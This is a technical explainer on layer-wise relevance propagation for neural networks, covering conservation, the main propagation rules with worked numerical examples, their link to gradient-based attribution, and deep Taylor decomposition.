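# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the difficulty of making it work on any neural network architecture

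## Attribution and the idea of propagating relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as its score for "cat" on one photograph. It works backward from the output, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer until every pixel has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to text, brain recordings and language models. The division takes a few lines of arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is that a sensible division depends on what the layer computes, and new kinds of network keep introducing new kinds of layer.

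### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together and adds a constant of its own, the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j)$$

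Here $x_i$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is the bias and $g$ is the activation function. A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and LRP runs afterwards without changing them.

The last layer of a classifier gives one raw score, called a logit, per class, and the last layer of a language model gives one per possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Explanation methods usually work on the logit, since a class's probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional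 Networks*, gave that reason for preferring logits when they generated images that a network would score highly for a given class.

The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute them all in one sweep from the output back to the input. Training depends on gradients, so the standard software libraries compute them automatically for almost any network a user can define, but LRP has had no equivalent automatic tool.

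Three families of network matter for what follows.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applying the same weights at every position, and usually pools neighbouring results into coarser maps. VGG-16, a popular example, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one 224-by-224-pixel image.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which can also be image patches. In its attention layers, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys, applies a softmax to the results to get attention weights, and uses those weights to mix the values. Attention therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a convolution multiplies the input by weights fixed during training.

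A state-space model replaces attention with a hidden state, a running summary of the sequence that it updates as it reads each token. Its computing time grows only linearly with the length of the sequence. Mamba is the best-known model of this family, and designers often interleave its layers with attention layers. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that Mamba blocks make up seven eighths of one such hybrid, Jamba. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong language modelling performance for both a pure state-space model and interleaved hybrids.

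### The attribution question

For one input and one output score, an attribution assigns each input feature, such as a pixel or token, a number that represents how much the feature contributed to the score.

People want attributions partly because a model can score well on accuracy while using a bad strategy. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues cite a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) cites work that also uses attributions to correct spurious behaviour in vision models and to steer the text that language models generate, so a misleading attribution can now do more damage than if it were only displayed as a picture.

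Attribution is easy for a linear model. If $f(x) = 2x_1 + 5x_2 - x_3$ and the input is $(4, 0, 3)$, the score is $8 + 0 - 3 = 5$, and the natural attribution is the three terms 8, 0 and −3. They add up to the score, and the negative term shows that $x_3$ lowered it. The gradient at the same input is $(2, 5, -1)$, which measures how the score would respond to a change in each feature rather than how much each feature contributed. Its largest entry belongs to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is 0 in this input and contributed nothing.

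Deep networks don't come as a sum with one term per input. Even the output of the small function $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, which Samek and colleagues use as an example, is hard to divide between its inputs, because $x$ and $y$ matter only jointly. If $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 12 belongs to the 3. Any attribution method needs a further principle to divide the output in cases like this, and the methods differ mainly in which principle they use.

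### Gradients, paths and perturbations

The simplest approach still uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel and displayed its absolute value as a "saliency map", which takes a single backward pass to compute. A bright pixel is one where a small change would change the logit a lot, so the map measures sensitivity and has the same drawback as in the linear example. Multiplying each derivative by its input (gradient times input) fixes the linear case exactly.

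In a nonlinear network, the gradient can miss an input's contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient assigns nothing to the only input, even though changing that input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

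Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input and multiplies the average by the change in each feature. In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½, the change is 2, and the input receives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the real input and at the baseline. One explanation requires between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

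Perturbation methods change a network's input and observe the output, without examining the network's internals. In an early version by Zeiler and Fergus, which *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes, a grey patch moves across the image while the experimenter records the probability of the correct class. LIME, a later method, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages that change over every possible order. Exact computation is infeasible for large inputs, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling and other approximations. Even these take a lot of computation. Sundararajan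 and colleagues point out that a single ordering for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network.

These methods can disagree on cases simple enough to check by hand. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is smaller all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about claims of the correct attribution for a network with billions of weights.

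### The 2015 proposal

Bach and his co-authors, most of them in Berlin, wanted to do for a deep network what the list of terms does for a linear model. They considered classifiers whose output is positive when the thing in question is present in the image, negative when it is absent, and zero when the classifier is maximally uncertain. They asked for one number $R_d$ per pixel such that

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

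with positive numbers for pixels that count as evidence for the object and negative numbers for evidence against it. The quantity to divide is the score itself. They called each share of it relevance.

Bach and colleagues had two objections to using the gradient at $x$ for this purpose. First, a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there, so the slopes need not add up to the score. Second, they wanted to explain how the input differs from a neutral one, where the score is zero, and the gradient need not point toward any nearby neutral input. It may point toward a local peak where the score has the same sign.

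*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient-based map highlights parts of the empty street. This is not exactly an error, because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the scooter score. But the empty street does not explain the score this photograph received, and the LRP map concentrates on the structures of the scooter.

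Layer-wise relevance propagation first runs the network on the input and stores the activations. It then assigns the output neuron relevance equal to its score. Suppose the score is 10 and three neurons feed the output. Each contributes its activation times the weight on its connection. If these contributions are 6, 5 and −1, the neurons receive relevance 6, 5 and −1. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If the neuron with relevance 6 has two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they get 4 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others receives the sum of its shares from them. The process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Apart from what the biases absorb, the relevance in each layer still adds up to 10, a property called conservation. The procedure takes about as long as one gradient computation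 and requires no altered inputs or retraining.

On an image of a handwritten 4, LRP assigned strong positive relevance for the class "4" to pixels in the blank gap at the top, since a stroke there would close the loop and make a 9. For the class "9", the same gap counted as evidence against. LRP can score a missing stroke because blank pixels are inputs too, and in the digit experiments they had the value −1 rather than 0. LRP was also applied to a ready-made network for classifying photographs into 1,000 categories. For a tabby cat, relevance fell on the fur but also on the road surface underneath, which had a similar colour and texture.

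Some researchers dispute that a conserved total makes a good attribution. Lundberg and Lee place LRP in a broad class of methods whose scores sum to roughly the output. They prove that, for a fixed definition of a missing feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features. LRP does not guarantee this. How much that matters depends on whether one finds the conditions compelling and can carry out the computation that Shapley values require.

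### A simple method that needs rebuilding

The 2015 paper defined LRP as a set of constraints and left open exactly how to divide relevance. It offered several formulas for the division, called propagation rules, and said that the choice might be specific to the model or the problem. These formulas apply directly where a neuron's output is a function of a sum in which each term depends on a single input, as in convolutions and ordinary fully connected layers. Some layers already in use in 2015 did not have this form, including one that rescales each activation by the size of neighbouring activations, and for these the paper used an approximation.

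Even image classifiers of that period needed different rules. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) compared a convolutional network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors. They treated positive and negative contributions separately in the network. They used another rule, with a large stabilising constant, for the Fisher vectors because their mixed signs can make the division unstable. Samek and colleagues concluded the same year that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

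This dependence is a theoretical problem as well as a practical one. A gradient depends only on the function that a network computes, whereas LRP also depends on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that LRP can therefore give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs on every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the milder view that the standard rules avoid this problem within particular families of architecture, but custom rules may bring it back. The rules for transformers are largely custom, so the problem may remain for them.

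Transformers made the practical problem much worse. Their attention weights depend on the input, as do the means and variances used to normalise each token's features. Both break conservation under the older rules, so researchers had to devise special treatments for them. According to *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), the LxT library for LRP on transformers supported a short list of models, including Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, BERT and GPT-2, and its developers had to maintain a modified copy of each model's code.

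Lee and Millan Arias trace the difficulty to the level at which people write the rules. Existing tools attach a rule to each module, a named building block such as a linear layer or an attention block, and designers can invent any number of new kinds of module. But modules are built from a much smaller set of tensor operations (such as additions and multiplications on arrays of numbers), which the software already records to compute gradients. They propose writing the rules for those operations instead.

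## Conservation and the basic propagation rules

Conservation is the main condition on an LRP rule, whether the rule covers a whole module or a single addition. It can hold at one neuron, across one layer, or from the output to the pixels.

### Conservation at a neuron, in a layer and end to end

Let $R_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$, and let $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the part of it that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below. Bach and colleagues call these parts messages and build LRP on two equations:

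$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The equation on the left is local conservation: the messages leaving a neuron add up to the relevance it had. The equation on the right defines a lower neuron's relevance as the sum of the messages it receives. Together they imply conservation for the layer, because adding up all the messages by sender gives the same total as adding them up by recipient:

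$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_i R_i$$

If every layer conserves the total, the relevance of the pixels adds up to the score $f(x)$, which is end-to-end conservation.

The reverse implications don't hold. A method could keep each layer's total fixed while shifting relevance between unconnected neurons, or give the pixels scores that add up to $f(x)$ without assigning anything to the hidden neurons. Rule designers mostly work with the local condition because they can check it on one neuron without knowing the rest of the network.

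Integrated gradients has a similar-looking property called completeness, which means that its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Take $f(x) = 2x + 3$ at $x = 4$, where the output is 11. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns 8 to $x$, because the output at the baseline is already 3. The simplest LRP rule also assigns 8 to $x$, but it distributes the full 11 and assigns the remaining 3 to the bias. A rule with strict conservation among the inputs would have to assign all 11 to $x$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists layer-wise conservation as implying completeness, but this is true only if the output at the baseline is zero. Completeness depends only on the function's values at two points, whereas layer-wise conservation depends on how the designer arranged the computation into layers.

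### Five rules on one neuron

Input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, whose pre-activation is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. Our test case is a ReLU neuron with inputs $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, weights 1 and −1, and no bias. The contributions are 3 and −1, which sum to 2, and ReLU leaves this unchanged. We assume the neuron's relevance is also 2.

The plain rule, which the literature often calls LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

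$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

In the test case, $x_1$ receives 3 and $x_2$ receives −1. The messages can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Changing the second weight to −2.9 reduces the sum to 0.1. If the neuron still has relevance 2, the messages become 60 and −58. They still add up to 2, but such large values of opposite sign make a poor explanation.

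The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the original neuron sends 2.4 to $x_1$ and −0.8 to $x_2$. These add up to 1.6, so 0.4 of the original 2 is lost. The neuron with the near-cancellation now sends 10 and about −9.7, and loses five sixths of its relevance. The epsilon rule never changes the proportions within one neuron, so the ratio of 3 to −1 stays the same. It shrinks the messages of neurons with small sums more than those of neurons with large sums, which removes some noise from the map but also loses relevance. As $\varepsilon$ grows very large, all of the relevance is lost.

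The gamma rule keeps the total and changes the proportions instead. It adds a bonus to the positive weights, with $w^+ = \max(w, 0)$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the weight of 1 becomes 2 and the weight of −1 is unchanged. The adjusted contributions are 6 and −1, their sum is 5, and the messages are 2.4 and −0.4. For an active ReLU neuron with non-negative inputs and no bias, the original sum is positive, so increasing the positive weights can only move the denominator further from zero.

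The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pots:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the messages are 4 and −2. In their 2016 overview, Samek and colleagues recommend this setting for its sharp heatmaps and say it works for a wide range of networks. In the 2015 paper, the rule has a plus sign and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the same setting appears there as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$.

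The alpha-beta rule divides a neuron's relevance between its positive and negative contributions in proportions set only by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, regardless of how large those contributions are. If the second weight in the test case were −0.01 instead of −1, a neuron with relevance 2 would still send 4 and −2 to its inputs, although $x_2$ had almost no effect on the sum. The rule also requires contributions of both signs. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is zero divided by zero. Code that treats this fraction as zero distributes $\alpha R_j$, twice the right amount at this setting, unless it makes an exception for such neurons.

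Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether. For non-negative inputs it reads

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+} R_j$$

and the test neuron sends 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The gamma rule approaches the same result as $\gamma$ grows. Samek and colleagues point out that a separately proposed method, Excitation Backprop, uses this division too, and the rule also has a derivation from Taylor expansions. Its weakness is that a positive output can never produce negative relevance, so the map can't show evidence against a class.

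| Rule | Setting | Message to $x_1$ | Message to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma | $\gamma = 1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta | $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Z-plus | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The simplified z-plus formula and the gamma rule both rely on non-negative inputs. ReLU guarantees these in the hidden layers, but normalised pixel values can be negative. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to implementing LRP, therefore uses a different rule at the first layer, based on the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

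### The share of the bias

Now give the test neuron a bias of 2. The sum and the output rise to 4, and suppose the relevance rises to 4 with them. The plain rule still sends 3 and −1, because the contributions haven't changed. Only 2 of the 4 units reach the inputs and the bias absorbs the rest. In general

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( 1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j} \right)$$

A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −1, the output is 1 but the inputs still receive 3 and −1, so the total relevance grows from 1 at the output to 2 at the inputs. This is why Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, write end-to-end conservation with an "approximately equal" sign.

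Spreading the bias's share equally over the inputs, an option that Bach and colleagues mention, forces exact conservation. With the bias of 2, each input would receive one extra unit, making 4 and 0. Leaving the bias out of the denominator also forces exact conservation, and gives 6 and −2. Both pairs add up to 4. The inputs' contributions to the neuron are the same in both cases, and nothing in the network indicates which pair describes them better.

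### The plain rule and the gradient

On networks built from ReLUs, the plain rule turns out to be gradient times input. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some coefficient, $R_j = x_j c_j$. At the output neuron $c = 1$, since its relevance is its activation. Substituting this into the plain rule and adding up the messages gives

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j} c_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j} c_j$$

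Backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ by nearly the same recursion:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ij} \, g'(z_j) \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The only difference is that LRP uses the ratio $g(z)/z$ where backpropagation uses the slope $g'(z)$. For a ReLU, both equal 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. The coefficients therefore equal the derivatives, and the relevance of each input is the input times its derivative. In the test neuron, multiplying the gradient $(1, -1)$ by the input $(3, 1)$ element by element gives 3 and −1 again.

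Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result in this form for the epsilon rule with a negligibly small $\varepsilon$. Their proof keeps the biases in the denominator, so the equality also holds in ReLU networks with biases. However, the attributions add up to the output only if the biases are removed.

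With other activation functions, the ratio and the slope differ. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which is harmless. The sigmoid function equals ½ at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ its ratio is about 50, while its slope is never more than ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and they suspect that this blow-up near zero is the cause. A small denominator also produced the 60 and −58 above. In a pure ReLU network under the plain rule, a neuron with a small sum can't start the blow-up, because its activation is also small and its relevance shrinks with it.

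Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to gradients, but on the most common kind of network, their simplest rule is equivalent to an established gradient method. Anything LRP adds on such networks has to come from the gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules, or from an $\varepsilon$ large enough to change the relevance scores noticeably.

### Conservation from Euler's identity

The link to gradients also explains when the plain rule conserves, by way of an old result of Euler's. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$:

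$$f(t x) = t^k f(x)$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $t$ and then set $t = 1$. The chain rule gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of gradient times input over all the inputs, so these attributions add up to $k$ times the output and conserve it when $k = 1$.

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, since doubling the input of a linear layer or a ReLU doubles its output, and so does doubling the input of a stack of them. The network's gradient is also constant along the line from just above zero to the input, so its average along that line equals the gradient at the input. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) sets out, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and the plain rule therefore all give the same attributions on these networks.

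Biases break the scaling, because they stay fixed while the input grows. Counting them as additional inputs repairs it. If every bias in the network scales along with $x$, the whole function has degree 1 again, and Euler's identity becomes

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j} = f(x)$$

The second sum is the relevance that the biases absorb. For the test neuron with a bias of 2, the identity is $3 - 1 + 2 = 4$.

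Other operations have different degrees of homogeneity. The product $f = xy$ has degree 2. At $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, gradient times input assigns 12 to each factor, 24 in total for an output of 12. The ratio $f = x/(x + y)$ has degree 0, because scaling both inputs by the same factor leaves it unchanged. At $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, the output is 0.75, but the attributions are 0.1875 and −0.1875, which sum to zero. A network that multiplies and normalises its activations, as transformers do in every block, will create or destroy relevance at those operations unless they have special rules.

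### Detaching

Since LRP differs from backpropagation only in certain factors, an implementer can use a deep learning library's automatic differentiation for most of the computation. A common technique is detaching, which lets the user mark any computed quantity as a constant so that the backward pass computes no derivative through it.

To apply the plain rule to an activation function $g$, replace $g(z)$ in the forward pass with

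$$z \cdot \left[ \frac{g(z)}{z} \right]_{\text{detached}}$$

The value is still $g(z)$, so the network's output doesn't change. But the derivative with respect to $z$ is now the ratio $g(z)/z$, which is what LRP needs. Computing the gradient as usual and multiplying it by the input then gives the relevance.

The gamma rule works similarly, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* implements rules by detaching a ratio like this one. In the test neuron with $\gamma = 1$, the sum with adjusted weights is 5 and the true sum is 2. Multiplying the adjusted sum by the detached ratio 2/5 keeps the forward value at 2. The gradient is the adjusted weights times 0.4, or $(0.8, -0.4)$, and multiplying it by the inputs gives 2.4 and −0.4, as in the table.

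Montavon goes through the network one layer at a time, in four steps:

1. Run the layer forward with the adjusted weights.
2. Divide the relevance arriving from above by the result, and hold this quotient constant.
3. Take the gradient of the forward result weighted by the quotient.
4. Multiply by the layer's inputs.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes the z-plus rule in terms of a layer's existing forward and backward methods because the software already has fast forward and backward code for convolutions.

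Some implementers overwrite the gradient instead. Ancona and colleagues published a five-line override for the TensorFlow library. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that Zennit, a library of attribution methods, attaches functions to individual modules to replace the normal gradient with the one the chosen rule requires. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* also replaces the gradient for SiLU, an activation function common in language models. SiLU is $z$ multiplied by the sigmoid of $z$, so its ratio $g(z)/z$ is the sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1 and avoids the blow-up described above.

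*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients (25 function evaluations per image) and 2.4 for covering up patches of the image.

Detaching also involves a decision about what to explain, because no relevance flows through a constant. In the earlier example of the product of 3 and 4, if the implementer detaches $y$, the function has degree 1 in $x$, and $x$ receives all 12. Detaching $x$ gives all 12 to $y$. Detaching neither and halving the gradient gives 6 to each. All three versions conserve the output exactly, so a conservation check might catch a bug in the code but can't be used to distinguish them.

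### How much conservation settles

Conservation imposes one equation per neuron. In the small digit classifier in Montavon's tutorial, each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 inputs, so 783 of its 784 messages can be chosen freely.

A rule can conserve relevance and still be useless. If every neuron split its relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values and weights, the test neuron would send 1 to each of $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a fully connected network without biases, every pixel in every image would receive the same relevance, and the total would still be correct. Bach and colleagues give a less obvious counterexample, in which each input's share is proportional to the absolute value of its contribution. For the earlier linear model, with its terms 8, 0 and −3, the shares are about 3.6, 0 and 1.4. They add up to 5, but the feature that lowered the score receives positive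 relevance, as if it had raised the score.

For this reason the 2015 paper also suggests requiring that, when a neuron's relevance and its sum are both positive, a larger positive contribution should not receive a smaller share. This constraint would exclude equal shares only if it required larger contributions to receive strictly larger shares, and it does not exclude the absolute-value rule. Samek and colleagues say in the 2016 overview that a good decomposition must also meet other criteria, such as a sensible ratio of positive to negative scores, but they give no value for that ratio.

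Biases cause a different kind of failure. Take a two-input version of the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against the gradient,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

at the input $(1, 1)$. The ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the final output of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias. The bias takes all of the relevance, and both inputs receive zero. Every rule in the table has this result, since each makes a neuron's share proportional to its activation and the hidden neuron's activation is 0. The accounts balance perfectly if the bias counts as a recipient. Yet at $(0, 0)$ the output is 0, so the inputs clearly made a difference. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline assigns 0.5 to each.

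Spreading each bias's share equally over the neuron's inputs also gives 0.5 each, but so would any method that treats the two inputs alike and assigns a total of 1, because the inputs are interchangeable here. Replacing $x_2$ with $3x_2$ breaks this symmetry, and the results then differ. Integrated gradients assigns ¼ to $x_1$ and ¾ to $x_2$, while the plain rule with equal spreading of the biases assigns ⅙ and ⅚, although both pairs add up to 1.

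Conservation fixes only the total of the attributions, so many different attributions can satisfy it. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter family of conditions called sensitivity-$n$, which require that, for every set of $n$ inputs, the attributions add up to the change in output when all $n$ are set to zero. When $n$ is the full number of inputs, this is completeness with a zero baseline. For the product of 3 and 4, no attribution can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so sensitivity-1 requires an attribution of 12 for each factor, while sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to total 12. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study, including the epsilon rule, satisfies the condition for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

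Conservation constrains the rules but doesn't determine which one to use, so in practice people choose by trying them. For VGG-16, Montavon uses the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower layers, the epsilon rule in the middle layers and the plain rule at the top. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main drawback of these rules is that users have to adjust the parameters, or mix the rules, for each dataset. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) still tests the choice, comparing the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules on one fixed model so that only the rule can cause differences.

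Those differences can change what a user concludes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a VGG-16 network retrained to guess people's ages from photographs. Applying the epsilon rule to every layer produced a cluttered map in which the sign of the relevance flipped from one spot to the next. A mixture of rules produced a readable map, in which a man's baldness counted as evidence for the age groups 0–2 and 60+ and against 25–32. The readable map is more useful if it is correct, but its readability is weak evidence that it is. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge attributions by eye favour the ones that match their expectations, possibly over ones that reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

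## Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification for the rules

Conservation leaves the choice of rule open, so the choice needs further argument. The best-known argument came after Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015. That December, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) called the choice of rules mainly heuristic and offered a derivation, which appeared in a journal in 2017. This derivation is easy to misattribute to the original LRP paper, because the two papers share five authors and both discuss Taylor expansions. The LRP paper, however, presented Taylor expansions as an alternative to propagating relevance, not as the source of its rules.

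### Expanding the whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point, plus its slopes there times the distance moved in each input. If the function is zero at the reference point $\tilde{x}$, then

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one input variable and can serve as its relevance. The reference point $\tilde{x}$ is called a root point, and Montavon and colleagues look for one close to the input $x$ where the function is zero. They illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so $x - \tilde{x}$ contains only the building.

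This works poorly for a whole network because finding the nearest root takes many evaluations of the network, and the search can fail. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists two more difficulties that the method's developers acknowledge. Tiny changes to an image can greatly change a deep network's output, so the nearest root may differ from the image by an amount too small to interpret. The gradient of a deep network is also noisy, even where the network's output is accurate.

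Montavon and colleagues tried a single Taylor expansion on a network with 400 hidden neurons, trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They settled for expanding around the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. Most of the relevance that reached the pixels fell on the correct digit, but a large fraction of the total was lost to the higher-order terms. With a second layer of nonlinearity, the relevance maps became noisy and incomplete.

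### One root point per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition instead uses many small expansions. It treats the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root point for that function, and uses the first-order terms as messages.

To write $R_j$ as such a function, assume that it equals the neuron's activation times a positive constant $c_j$. For a ReLU neuron,

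$$R_j = c_j \max\left(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

Suppose the neuron is active, with a positive sum $z_j$. Starting from the actual inputs, move in a straight line to $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - t v_i$, where the direction $v$ is still to be chosen. The sum falls by $\sum_k v_k w_{kj}$ for each unit of $t$, so it reaches zero at

$$t = \frac{z_j}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}}$$

The ReLU has a kink at exactly zero, so Samek and colleagues stop at an infinitesimally small positive value, where the slope of $R_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is still $c_j w_{ij}$. Multiplying this slope by the distance moved, $t v_i$, gives the message:

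$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j w_{ij} \, t v_i = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}} \, c_j z_j = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

The messages add up to $R_j$ for every direction with a nonzero denominator. The rule therefore depends entirely on $v$.

For non-negative inputs, one option is to shrink the inputs with positive weights toward zero and leave the others unchanged. Then $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere, so $v_i w_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}^+$. Substituting this into the formula gives the z-plus rule.

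The root point must also be a possible input. At $t = 1$, all the inputs with positive weights have reached zero, so only the negative contributions and the bias remain. If the bias is zero or negative, the sum at that point can't be positive, so the line must have reached a root while every input was still non-negative. If the bias is positive, the root can lie outside the possible inputs. The test neuron from the previous section, with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 1 and −1, has a sum of 4 if its bias is 2. Its root is then at $t = 4/3$, where $x_1 = -1$, a value that no ReLU can output. Montavon and colleagues therefore require non-positive biases. For ready-made networks that don't meet this condition, they treat each positive bias as an additional neuron that can receive relevance.

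Pixels need another direction because they can be negative. Suppose pixel $i$ can take values from $l_i \le 0$ to $h_i \ge 0$. Move each pixel toward the value that would suppress the neuron most, which is $l_i$ if its weight is positive and $h_i$ if its weight is negative. With $w^- = \min(w, 0)$, the result is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \left( x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^+ - h_k w_{kj}^- \right)} R_j$$

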